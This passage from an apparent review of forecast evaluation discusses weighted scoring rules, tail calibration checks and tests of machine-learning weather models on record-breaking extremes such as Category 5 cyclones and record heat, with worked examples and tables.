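Σ log f₁(y) − Σ log f₀(y).

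The log-likelihood ratio of two forecasts is the difference between their total logarithmic scores, and a weighted score discards some of the information in it. When Lerch and colleagues compared a standard normal forecast with a t-distribution of the same variance, the test based on the unweighted logarithmic score came close to the theoretical maximum power. For thresholds far in the tail, it was much more powerful than the tests based on weighted scores.

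They then tried a setting designed to favour weighted scores, with 100 outcomes and two imperfect forecasts that differed only for positive values. When the truth was normal, tests with the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood improved as the threshold rose. When the truth had a heavy right tail, the same tests increasingly favoured the forecast whose tail was too light. If no outcome exceeds the threshold, these scores depend only on the forecasts' tail probabilities, and the forecast with the smallest tail probability scores best. An outcome from the heavy-tailed distribution has a 0.8% probability of exceeding 4, so 44% of samples of 100 contain no value above 4, and in all of those samples weighted scores with a threshold of 4 favour the light tail.

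Holzmann and Klar object that these experiments ignored the main reason for using a weighted score, which is that a user may not care how a forecast performs outside the region of interest. They simulated 100 standard normal outcomes and compared two forecasts, one correct except for a left tail that was too heavy and the other correct except for a right tail that was too heavy. Unweighted scores could not distinguish them because they were equally wrong overall, but scores weighted towards the right tail favoured the forecast that was correct there. Holzmann and Klar also proved that, for independent outcomes and one-sided tests, the censored likelihood gives the most powerful test among scores that depend only on the forecast in the region of interest.

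They found a similar split in daily returns on the S&P 500 share index up to 2016, comparing a volatility model with normal shocks to one with heavier-tailed t-distributed shocks over 1,505 days. The t-distributed version was better overall under the logarithmic score (t = 3.31), and better for losses of more than 1% under the censored likelihood (t = 2.61). For gains of more than 1%, the normal version was slightly better, though not significantly (t = −1.77).

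The two positions are compatible. The unweighted logarithmic score is generally better at detecting that a forecast is wrong somewhere, including in the tail. A weighted score is preferable, despite its lower power, when each forecast may be better in a different part of the distribution and only one part matters to the user. Reporting both takes little extra effort.

### US growth and inflation

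Lerch and colleagues also compared four models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. Two forecast each variable from its own past values alone. The other two forecast growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates together. In each pair, one model had fixed coefficients and volatility, and the other let them drift over time. The table gives results for growth one quarter ahead, with extremes defined as quarterly growth below 0.1%. About a tenth of the quarters had growth that low.

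| Model | CRPS, all quarters | CRPS, extreme quarters only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable, fixed | 0.330 | 0.654 | 0.062 |
| One variable, drifting | 0.292 | 0.659 | 0.052 |
| Four variables, fixed | 0.385 | 0.827 | 0.062 |
| Four variables, drifting | 0.359 | 0.798 | 0.059 |

The drifting one-variable model was best over all quarters and under the threshold-weighted score. On the extreme quarters alone, it did slightly worse than the fixed version, and much worse under the logarithmic score (2.02 against 1.63). For inflation, scoring only the extremes gave the absurd result that all four models appeared to forecast the current quarter less well than the quarter a year later. The fixed one-variable model, for instance, had a CRPS of 0.214 for the current quarter and 0.157 for the later one. This problem disappeared under the threshold-weighted score.

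The differences between models were generally less significant under the threshold-weighted score than under the ordinary CRPS, as the Neyman–Pearson argument would suggest. About ten extreme quarters are too few to rank four models' tail forecasts firmly.

### Why no score can settle the shape of the tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that a forecast with the wrong tail can come arbitrarily close to the best possible expected score, whichever proper score the evaluator uses. A shortage of data is therefore only part of the difficulty.

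Let G be the true distribution and H one with a heavier tail, and let the forecast be the mixture M = λH + (1 − λ)G for some small λ. Far enough out, the tail of M is practically all from H, however small λ is, so M has the wrong tail. Write S(M, G) for the expected score of forecast M when the truth is G. The expected score under a mixture is the same mixture of expected scores, so

(1 − λ) S(M, G) = S(M, M) − λ S(M, H).

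Because the score is proper, S(M, M) is at most S(G, M), and S(M, H) is at least S(H, H). Substituting both and rearranging gives

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) · [S(G, H) − S(H, H)].

The bracket is a fixed number, so the gap shrinks to zero as λ does. For example, if G is standard normal, a mixture of 99% G and 1% of a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom assigns values above 5 about 130 times their true probability, yet its expected CRPS is worse by only about one part in a million. Allen and colleagues extended the result to collections of proper scores, so adding more scores doesn't solve the problem.

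Average scores therefore cannot reliably determine the shape parameter of a fitted tail or the upper bound of a temperature distribution. The theorem concerns tails that are too heavy, but the logarithmic score penalizes a bound that is too low much more severely, because any outcome above the bound gets an infinite score. The distribution fitted to Pacific Northwest heat before 2021 would have received an infinite logarithmic score but a finite CRPS.

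Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users usually need a high quantile, or the average loss beyond one, and rarely the shape parameter itself. Scores can assess both the quantile and the average loss, although the average loss has to be scored together with its quantile. They can also assess the probability of passing a particular threshold. For predictable extremes this is usually enough, since what matters is whether the forecast raised the probability on the right days. Tail calibration is a separate check on the forecast's tail.

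### Choosing thresholds

How much a comparison can show depends largely on the number of extreme outcomes. In the kinked-curve example, the skewed density gives a price below −5 a probability of 6.7%, and the normal density gives it 2.6%. If we score only this yes/no event with the logarithmic score, the expected difference reaches two standard errors after about 460 independent hours, which would include about 31 prices below −5. If the true probability were 0.1% and the wrong forecast were too low by the same factor, it would take about 33,000 hours, which would include about 33 events. With fewer than about 30 independent exceedances of a threshold, a comparison can therefore detect only very large errors. If the threshold is above every outcome in the test, the comparison will always favour the forecast with the lightest tail.

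Evaluators should choose thresholds before seeing the scores, preferably at levels where someone would act, and report scores at several thresholds alongside the unweighted score. If the ranking changes only at the highest threshold, the change probably reflects a handful of cases. Biegert and colleagues found that the ranking of their weather models stayed largely the same across thresholds, including ones at the level of past records.

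The weight can increase gradually instead of jumping at a threshold. For daily rainfall in Sydney, Taggart used a weight that rises from 0 at 35.8 mm, a level exceeded about 12 times a year, to 1 at 42.2 mm, exceeded about six times a year. Lerch and colleagues also used a normal distribution function centred on the threshold as the weight. It is positive everywhere, so ordinary outcomes still contribute a little to the score.

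When a comparison pools different places or seasons, one threshold may be extreme in some and routine in others. Biegert and colleagues therefore allow each case its own threshold and subtract it from both the forecast and the outcome. Differences in scale can still distort the average, because a station where rainfall varies ten times as much contributes a CRPS roughly ten times as large. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) addresses this excess weight on heavy-tailed cases, and one of its remedies is the censored likelihood.

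### When extremes cluster

Extremes often come in groups, because one heatwave covers many days and one windless week produces dozens of high prices. The outcomes in a group are not independent, so a test that assumes they are will exaggerate the evidence. Suppose a year of hourly prices contains 90 spikes and forecast A scores better on 75 of them. If the spikes all come from six cold spells and A is better in five, the evidence is much weaker, because A would be better in at least five of the six about 11% of the time even if the two forecasts were equally good.

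The variance estimate in the Diebold–Mariano test can allow for this, but the standard settings may not reach far enough. One estimator that Lerch and colleagues describe is

σ̂² = γ₀ + 2 Σ (1 − j/J) γⱼ, summed over j = 1 to J,

where γⱼ is the covariance between score differences j steps apart and J is the largest whole number up to n^(1/4). For a year of hourly data, J is 9, so the estimate ignores any correlation between hours nine or more apart. A cold spell lasts for days.

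Block resampling is a simple alternative. The evaluator calculates the hourly difference in score between the two forecasts, cuts this series into blocks longer than a typical episode (two weeks, for example), and draws blocks at random with replacement until the new series is as long as the original. Repeating this a few thousand times and recording the average difference each time gives a range of plausible values. If the range includes zero, the evaluator cannot tell from the test period which forecast is better. When the data cover many locations, each block should contain all locations for the same dates, because one weather system can affect them all.

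Resampling can only reuse episodes already in the record. When there are just five or six, the range it gives is unreliable, and listing the score difference for each episode is more informative.

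## Checking calibration in the tail and at each forecast level

Scores rank forecasts, but even the best-scoring forecast can give wrong probabilities. A trader who acts on a 10% chance of a price collapse needs collapses to follow such warnings about 10% of the time. The probabilities also have to be right on dangerous days and safe days separately, because opposite errors can cancel in an average.

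### PIT histograms by forecast level

The basic check sorts the PIT values of past forecasts into ten equal bins between 0 and 1, and each bin should hold about 10% of them. A U shape means the predictive distributions are too narrow, a hump means they are too wide, and a slope means the forecasts are generally too high or too low. For an ensemble of 50 members, the evaluator counts how many members lie below each outcome. If the ensemble is calibrated, the 51 possible counts are equally common.

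A constant-shape density can pass this check and still fail at every forecast level. In the kinked-curve example, the median forecast was 26 euros when the forecast volume was 3 GW above the kink, and 21 euros when it was 0.5 GW above. Suppose the two kinds of hour are equally common, and a forecaster adds to each median forecast a past error drawn at random from both kinds. The table gives the share of PIT values in each bin.

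| PIT value | All hours | Forecast price 26 | Forecast price 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% | 19.9% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 10% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 10% | 18.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 10% | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| Each tenth above 0.4 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The overall histogram is flat because the errors the forecaster adds have the same distribution as the errors that occur. Any method that reuses pooled past errors will pass this check as long as the future resembles the past. Within the two groups, though, the largest falls are almost absent at 26 euros and twice as common as forecast at 21. The forecaster gives similar probabilities to an unforeseeable outlier and a predictable extreme. It puts the probability of a price below −5 euros at 2.2% in the first group and 3.3% in the second, when the correct figures are 0.003% and 6.7%.

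The evaluator should group the forecasts by something known beforehand, such as the forecast level, the spread or the wind forecast. Grouping by the outcome would make even the ideal forecast look biased, for the same reason that scoring only the extremes does. Three to five groups of similar size are usually enough to start with, but groups need to be narrow where conditions change quickly. A single group from 20 to 27 euros would hide the whole problem in the table.

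In *Regression diagnostics meets forecast evaluation*, Gneiting and Resin call the ideal behind these checks auto-calibration, meaning that outcomes look like random draws from the predictive distributions. Formally, among all occasions with the same forecast F, outcomes at or below y occur with frequency F(y), for every y. Forecasts rarely repeat exactly, so grouping them by level tests this only approximately.

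Grouping forecasts by their spread is also useful. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared the spread of temperature ensembles with the size of their errors, separately for forecasts with small and large spread. One machine-learning model, WeatherGen, was well calibrated overall but slightly too confident when its spread was large, which is when users most need the spread to be right.

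### Whether extremes occur as often as forecast

A flat PIT histogram is weak evidence that a forecast is calibrated in the tail. Allen and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each day the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between a uniform distribution from −1 to 1 and a uniform distribution from 0 to 2. The lower forecast produces PIT values between 0.5 and 1 and the higher one produces values between 0 and 0.5, so the histogram is flat. But the forecast probability of an outcome above 0.9 is 5% on some days and 55% on others, an average of 30%, when the true probability is 10%.

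Allen and colleagues therefore check separately how often outcomes exceed a high threshold t and how far above it they go. For the frequency, they use the occurrence ratio:

number of outcomes above t / sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t.

A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts gave extremes too little probability. For the size of the exceedances, they use the excess PIT, which is the outcome's position within the part of the predictive distribution above t:

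z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

For a calibrated forecast, the excess PIT values of the outcomes above t spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are close to 1, the forecast tail is too light. The combined ratio puts the two checks together:

R(u) = number of outcomes above t with z ≤ u / sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t.

This quantity should follow the diagonal from 0 to 1 when plotted against u, and its value at u = 1 is the occurrence ratio. For low extremes, the evaluator can reverse the sign of the outcomes and forecasts and use the same formulas.

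Here are ten invented hourly forecasts with a threshold of 100 euros.

| Hour | Forecast probability of a price above 100 | Price above 100? | PIT of the outcome | Excess PIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | No | | |
| 2 | 0.02 | No | | |
| 3 | 0.05 | No | | |
| 4 | 0.05 | No | | |
| 5 | 0.06 | No | | |
| 6 | 0.10 | No | | |
| 7 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.30 | No | | |
| 9 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.90 |
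| 10 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The probabilities add up to 2 and three prices exceeded 100 euros, so the occurrence ratio is 1.5. In hour 9, the forecast put half its probability above 100 euros, and the excess PIT is (0.95 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.90. The combined ratio is 0 below u = 0.6, then rises to 0.5 at u = 0.6, 1.0 at u = 0.8 and 1.5 at u = 0.9. These results suggest that the forecasts were too low, but ten hours are too few to establish this. If the forecasts were calibrated, the number of exceedances would have a standard deviation of about 1, so three exceedances instead of the expected two would not be unusual.

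An evaluator needs both checks. If a forecaster with a fixed predictive distribution halves every probability above the threshold, the excess PIT values remain uniform but the occurrence ratio is 2. For the misinformed forecaster from the exponential–gamma model, whose rate is unrelated to the real one, the occurrence ratio is exactly 1 at every threshold, but the excess PIT values pile up near 1 as the threshold rises.

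Allen and colleagues define a forecast as tail calibrated if the combined ratio approaches the diagonal as the threshold rises towards the highest possible outcome. Nobody can observe this limit, so evaluators calculate the ratio at several high thresholds and look for a trend.

### Forecasts that ignore current information

Suppose another forecaster had stated 20% in all ten hours. Those probabilities also add up to 2, so the occurrence ratio is again 1.5. To tell the two forecasters apart, the evaluator has to use the information that was available, such as the wind forecast. If the wind forecast was low in hours 6 to 10, the evaluator can check the first and last five hours separately. The varying forecasts imply 0.2 exceedances in the first half and 1.8 in the second, the constant forecasts imply one in each, and the actual counts were 0 and 3.

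Allen and colleagues turn this into a general test by grouping the occasions by the information and calculating the combined ratio in each group. A forecast is tail calibrated relative to an information set if the ratio approaches the diagonal in every group.

Allen and colleagues illustrate the test with the exponential–gamma model, in which the outcome is exponential with a rate D that changes from day to day. The ideal forecaster sees D. The climatological forecaster gives the long-run distribution every day, and the extremist sees D but forecasts outcomes 1.4 times too large on average. They simulated a million outcomes and split them into three groups by D. The table gives exact occurrence ratios for equal thirds of the days, at the level that one outcome in 100 exceeds.

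| Forecaster | All days | Lowest third of D | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Climatological | 1 | 2.9 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Extremist | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The climatological forecaster passes the unconditional test and clearly fails the conditional one. About 98% of the exceedances fall on the third of days with the lowest D, yet this forecaster gives an exceedance the same 1% probability every day. Many of these exceedances were predictable extremes for anyone who could see D.

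The extremist fails both tests. Its excess PIT values are also not uniform, with 62% of exceedances in the lower half of the forecast tail at every threshold. Its miscalibration did not change as the threshold rose in the simulation either.

A good first step is to group cases by the forecast's own probabilities, because this needs no extra data. In another of Allen and colleagues' examples, a forecaster multiplies the correct probability of exceeding every high threshold by either 1.5 or 0.5, chosen at random. The overall occurrence ratio is 1 and the excess PIT values are uniform, but the ratio is 0.67 for the high forecasts and 2 for the low ones. This grouping cannot expose the climatological forecaster, whose forecast never changes, so the evaluator needs a variable from outside the forecast, such as the wind.

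### Tail checks on rain and heat

Allen and colleagues applied the tests to one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, which gave 81,548 pairs of forecasts and outcomes. They compared the raw 51-member ECMWF ensemble with three continuous distributions. One was a logistic distribution with the ensemble's mean and standard deviation. The other two were statistically corrected forecasts, one logistic and one GEV, with coefficients fitted to 20 years of past forecasts by minimising the CRPS. All three distributions put the probability of negative rainfall at zero.

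Of the two corrected forecasts, the logistic was about 1% better by CRPS, and both were well calibrated overall. But the logistic tails were much too light, so an evaluator who relied on the CRPS and the ordinary PIT histogram would have chosen the worse forecast for heavy rain. The raw ensemble was also badly miscalibrated in the tail, and more so at higher thresholds. A logistic distribution with the raw ensemble's mean and standard deviation was better calibrated in the tail but worse calibrated overall.

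Allen and colleagues used a binomial test to check the number of exceedances and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and expected curves, to check whether the excess PIT values were uniform. At 10 and 15 mm, both tests gave p-values of zero to numerical precision for all forecasts except the GEV. The GEV results were more mixed.

| Threshold | Approximate percentile of rainfall | GEV p-value, number of exceedances | GEV p-value, excess PIT |
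|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 97th | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 99th | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 99.5th | 0.04 | 0.83 |

Allen and colleagues describe the GEV forecasts as tail calibrated, which is a little generous. The excess PIT values pass only at the highest threshold, where small errors are harder to detect because there are only about 400 exceedances, compared with about 2,400 at 5 mm. But the tests also assume that the pairs are independent, although one storm can bring heavy rain to dozens of stations on the same day. The true p-values are therefore probably larger than the reported 0.04 and 0.01, which are weak evidence against the GEV. The logistic forecasts failed by so much that dependence is unlikely to explain it.

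An appendix repeats the analysis with a separate threshold for each station. The main text describes the conclusions as similar, but the appendix results are less favourable. Although forecast frequencies of extremes were more reliable than with a common threshold, none of the methods the appendix discusses had uniform excess PIT values, and the tails of the corrected forecasts were too light. The GEV's success may therefore depend partly on using the same threshold everywhere.

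For heat, Wessel and colleagues calculated occurrence ratios for three-day temperature forecasts over the world's land areas in 2022. They compared each forecast with temperatures from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour. For ECMWF's raw ensemble, the ratio rose from 1.14 at the 90th percentile to 1.48 for temperatures above the previous record, so records occurred about 1.5 times as often as forecast. After a standard correction with a normal density, the ratio was 0.89 at the 90th percentile and 0.72 for records, so the corrected forecasts gave extremes too much probability. The ratios for two machine-learning ensembles stayed between about 0.94 and 1.

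The corrected forecast looks better if the evaluator counts only misses. Depending on the lead time, 9–16% of records were above all its ensemble members, compared with 39–45% for the raw ensemble. This is partly because the corrected forecast predicted records too often, which a count of misses does not penalise.

The result also depends on which observations the evaluator treats as the truth. Wessel and colleagues found 795,818 record-breaking cases in one ECMWF dataset and 622,799 in another, with only 317,268 in both. Using the smaller set instead of the larger would lower an occurrence ratio by about a fifth, even with the same forecasts.

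### Training a model to get the tail right

Ordinary training can leave the tail wrong, so a forecaster can train the model with a different loss function. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* proposes using the threshold-weighted CRPS. Training this way improved forecasts of strong winds but tended to make forecasts worse overall.

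*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* compares this approach with a direct penalty on tail miscalibration. With n exceedances whose excess PIT values, in increasing order, are z₁ to zₙ, the penalty is the average of

|occurrence ratio × zᵢ − i/n|.

For the ten invented hours, this is 0.48, and for a perfectly calibrated tail it would be close to 0. The penalty has to include the occurrence ratio, because when the researchers penalised only the excess PIT values, those values became more uniform but the forecasts became much worse by every other measure.

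They tested both approaches on wind forecasts three days ahead at 124 British weather stations, with a threshold of 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5% of the training observations exceeded. They trained three kinds of model to minimise the CRPS alone, then retrained them with an extra term added to the CRPS. The table gives the change from the CRPS-only version, with positive numbers showing improvement.

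| Model | Extra term | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with a truncated normal density | Tail penalty | +65% | −187% | −4.77% |
| Linear regression with a truncated normal density | Weighted CRPS | +45% | −14% | −0.09% |
| Neural network with a truncated normal density | Tail penalty | +2% | −16% | −0.12% |
| Neural network with a truncated normal density | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +10% | −0.11% |
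| Generative neural network | Tail penalty | +57% | −42% | −0.98% |
| Generative neural network | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +1% | −0.15% |

The linear model was well calibrated overall to begin with, so its 187% fall in overall calibration was smaller in absolute terms than its gain in the tail. The weighted CRPS still seems the better choice in these tests, because it improved tail calibration by 45–49% in all three models and hardly affected the CRPS.

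The trade-off arises because the models are imperfect. If a model could represent the true distribution, both extra terms would lead to that distribution. In a simulation, the researchers mixed a forecast that was calibrated overall but not in the tail with one calibrated in the tail but not overall. Ordinary training gave the first forecast a weight of 72%, and the mixture was calibrated neither overall nor in the tail. A larger tail penalty moved the weight towards the second forecast.

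The researchers also trained each kind of neural network 100 times with different random starting points. The CRPS hardly varied between runs, but tail calibration varied a great deal. For the network with a truncated normal density, it ranged from fairly good to severely wrong. A forecaster who trains one network and checks only the CRPS could therefore end up with a badly calibrated tail without noticing. Both extra terms made tail calibration more consistent between runs.

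### Correcting the tail afterwards

When retraining is impractical, a forecaster can adjust the finished forecasts. Shahroudi and Kull (2026), in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, do this in two steps, with past forecasts held out from training. They first fit a smooth curve that converts each forecast probability of exceeding the threshold into how often outcomes exceeded it. Then they use the past excess PIT values to reshape the distribution above the threshold. If the forecast probability is 5% and the curve converts it to 8%, the method multiplies the probabilities below the threshold by 0.92/0.95, which preserves their relative sizes.

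On eight standard datasets, with the threshold at the 90th percentile, this correction lowered the average tail miscalibration of models trained on the CRPS from 17.4 to 13.6 percentage points and slightly improved the CRPS. Training with the weighted CRPS and then applying the correction gave the lowest miscalibration, 12.9 points. The method beat a correction based on the overall PIT histogram in 80 of 120 comparisons. In models already trained with a tail penalty, the method improved tail calibration but worsened the CRPS.

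This correction cannot add foresight that the forecast lacks. The new probability depends only on the old one, so a forecaster who states 1% every day will state some other constant every day after the correction. To distinguish riskier days from safer ones, the forecaster needs a new input.

### How many exceedances a check needs

Dividing the data by threshold, forecast level and PIT bin leaves few observations in each group. A year of hourly prices contains about 88 values above the 99th percentile. If these are spread evenly over four forecast levels, each level has about 22, and dividing each level into ten PIT bins leaves about two per bin. The rainfall study had about 400 exceedances of 15 mm, fewer than four per station.

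With so few values, histograms are mostly noise, so a cumulative curve of the excess PIT values is better. The table gives the approximate precision for independent exceedances. The last column uses a bound from Shahroudi and Kull to give the distance from the diagonal within which a calibrated forecast's curve stays at least 95% of the time.

| Exceedances | Standard error of the occurrence ratio | Distance of the excess PIT curve from the diagonal |
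|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22% | 0.30 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.14 |
| 400 | 5% | 0.07 |

Errors in frequency can therefore usually be detected before errors in size. The extremist's excess PIT curve is at most 0.12 from the diagonal, so a test at the 5% level needs roughly 120 exceedances to have a reasonable chance of detecting the deviation. The occurrence ratio of 0.42 can be detected with far fewer. If the forecasts imply 12 exceedances and only 5 occur, the probability of so few under calibration is about 2%.

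In Shahroudi and Kull's simulations, corrections fitted to very few exceedances sometimes made calibration worse, even when the original forecast needed no correction. Limiting the size of the correction when exceedances were few greatly reduced this harm.

With about 100 exceedances, a sensible plan is to split the hours into two groups, one with low forecast probabilities and one with high, and compare the expected and actual counts in each. Each group needs at least three expected exceedances, because when a calibrated forecast implies three, none will occur about 5% of the time.

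Suppose a forecaster gave a price spike a probability of 0.1% in 8,000 hours of the year and 10% in the other 760. The expected counts are 8 and 76. If 20 spikes occur in the low-probability hours and 64 in the others, the total matches the expected 84 and the overall occurrence ratio is 1. But the ratio in the low-probability hours is 2.5. If the forecast were calibrated and the hours independent, 20 or more spikes would occur there only about once in 4,000 years. This is strong evidence that the forecaster missed extremes, unless all 20 spikes came from one or two cold spells.

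## Testing machine-learning models on extremes outside their training data

A calibration check in the tail needs past exceedances, so it offers little help with events more extreme than any on record. Machine-learning models are most at risk of missing such events because they learn only from past data. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the record temperature is 40 °C and tomorrow's forecast is normal, with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. A new record then has a probability of 84%, which makes it a predictable extreme. A model that cannot produce values above 40 °C gives a new record zero probability, so the record becomes a missed extreme.

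Some methods, such as EasyUQ and random forests, cannot predict values beyond their training range because they only reuse past outcomes. A neural network has no strict upper limit, but beyond that range its output depends on how it happens to continue the patterns it learned. Physical weather models solve equations of motion, in which a past record has no special role.

An event that breaks a local record may still resemble examples in a model's global training data, because a temperature that is unprecedented in Dublin can be ordinary in Seville. Researchers therefore distinguish extrapolation, forecasting an event stronger than any in the training data, from translocation, applying examples from one region to another.

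### Withholding the strongest storms

The most direct test is to remove the strongest events from the training data and check whether the model can still forecast them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, 2025) did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather. Its training data come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. Sun and colleagues measured a cyclone's strength by its lowest sea-level pressure, which falls as the storm strengthens, and made five versions of the 1979–2015 data.

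| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| All tropical pressures below 988 hPa removed (roughly Categories 3 to 5) | Far too weak |
| The same removal, but only in the Western Pacific | Partly successful in the Western Pacific |
| The same removal, but only in the North Atlantic | Partly successful in the North Atlantic |

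Five networks were trained on each version of the training data and tested on the 20 Category 5 cyclones of 2018 to 2023, with forecasts starting from 51 slightly different states of the atmosphere. The networks trained without strong cyclones barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa, although these storms fell below 970 hPa. When a forecast began after a storm's pressure had fallen below the 988 hPa cut-off, these networks predicted that the storm would weaken. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable. These networks did about as well as the others on global weather, cyclone tracks and weaker cyclones, so the problem would not have shown up in an average score.

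These networks trained on plenty of low pressures from winter storms outside the tropics, but those storms, which have a different energy source and a different relationship between wind and pressure, didn't help. Strong cyclones from another ocean did help, and the networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms matched the fully trained ones on three of the 13 Category 5 storms there.

Sun and colleagues chose test storms that had reached Category 5, so the test does not count false alarms, and a network that strengthened every storm would have done well. The comparison is still informative because the networks differed only in their training data. Sun and colleagues tested a single model, though, and they expect but have not tested that others would behave the same way.

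The rain that flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024 was a natural test of translocation. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports that Dubai Airport received 144 mm, about a year and a half's worth, and that one station recorded 259.5 mm, apparently a national record. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that GraphCast forecast the event eight days ahead, although it was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) concludes that translocation may work when similar events have occurred elsewhere. One successful forecast of a famous event is weak evidence, however, because it doesn't show whether the model also gives false alarms for other deserts.

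### Scoring only record-breaking weather

Retraining a network many times takes a lot of computation. It takes less to score already trained models on weather that breaks the records in their training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) carried out the largest test of this kind in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They are a different group from the one that modelled the 2021 heatwave at US stations. They released a first version of the paper in August 2025 as *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

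One study defined a record for each land grid cell and calendar month from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from neighbouring cells in the same event. The study compared three networks that issue single-value forecasts (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast. The networks mostly had smaller errors over all cases, but HRES had smaller errors on the records at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The networks also forecast too few records, and they underestimated heat by more the further it exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap.

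Selecting cases because a record occurred creates the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and add two checks, and HRES again did better in both. The first compares warnings at many alarm thresholds, counting false alarms as well as misses. The second keeps only the cases in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast forecast a value above the record. This selection avoids the dilemma because it uses only information available beforehand. But it drops every record that either model failed to forecast, so a model that could not forecast above the record would leave no cases to compare.

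The growing underestimate is also weaker evidence of a cap than it appears. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that even an ideal forecast of the mean falls further short as the selected outcomes become more extreme. In the Gaussian model, the average shortfall was the outcome multiplied by the share of noise. That share is small for a two-day temperature forecast, so only a steep rise in the shortfall would suggest a cap.

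Wessel and colleagues raise another objection. Networks trained on squared error forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which is a muted value, while HRES simulates one possible outcome. This difference cannot fully explain the result. Suppose HRES were a random draw X from the predictive distribution whose mean m the network forecasts. Then, for any set of records,

average of (X − Y)² = average of (m − Y)² + average variance of X,

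so HRES would have the larger error even on the records. For HRES to win, it must have had better information, a lean towards extremes, or a more favourable set of observations. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the mean of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of record heat cases, when a random draw would be above it about half the time.

The results also depend on which observations the forecasts are scored against. Zhang and colleagues scored the standard networks against ERA5 but scored HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of the weather at the time. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, two days ahead, using the same observations for every model. All three networks had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when scored against the operational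 analysis. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the networks with either dataset, so the networks' weakness on wind seems more real than their weakness on temperature.

### Converting single values to distributions

Biegert and colleagues avoid comparing an average with a single simulation by converting both into predictive distributions. For each variable, location and lead time, they apply EasyUQ to a model's 702 forecasts from 2020 and the outcomes that followed. If F̂ is the distribution that EasyUQ gives for a forecast x, the threshold-weighted potential CRPS is

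twPCRPS(x, y) = twCRPS(F̂, y),

averaged over all cases, whether or not an extreme occurred. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings.

The score is only "potential" because Biegert and colleagues fit the conversion to the same outcomes that they score. Suppose a model forecasts 38, 39 and 40 °C on three days, and the temperatures turn out to be 38, 41 and 44 °C. EasyUQ converts the forecast of 40 to 44, and the model gets a perfect score even though its forecast was 4 degrees too low on the hottest day. The score depends only on how the model ranks the days, so a soft cap that preserves their order does not affect it. The networks can therefore contain more information about extremes than HRES, as Biegert and colleagues found, and still produce values that are too low, as Zhang and colleagues found. To use that information on a new record, a forecaster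 would have to extend the correction beyond the past data.

### Ensembles beyond the record

Newer networks produce ensembles, which need no conversion. For record heat three days ahead in 2022, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2, a Google DeepMind model also called FGN, had a Brier score 24% better than ECMWF's physical ensemble. Standard statistical correction improved the physical ensemble's score by 14%. WeatherNext 2 also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. But about half of the station records still exceeded every member of the machine-learning ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physical ensemble.

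Van Velthoven and colleagues moved the threshold further out, to r + ks, where r is the record, s is the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's maximum, and k sets the distance beyond the record. They compared four machine-learning ensembles with ECMWF's over land in 2022 using the threshold-weighted CRPS, and scored all cases to avoid the forecaster's dilemma. For heat two days ahead, the machine-learning ensembles were 18–34% better at the record and 55–62% better at k = 2.

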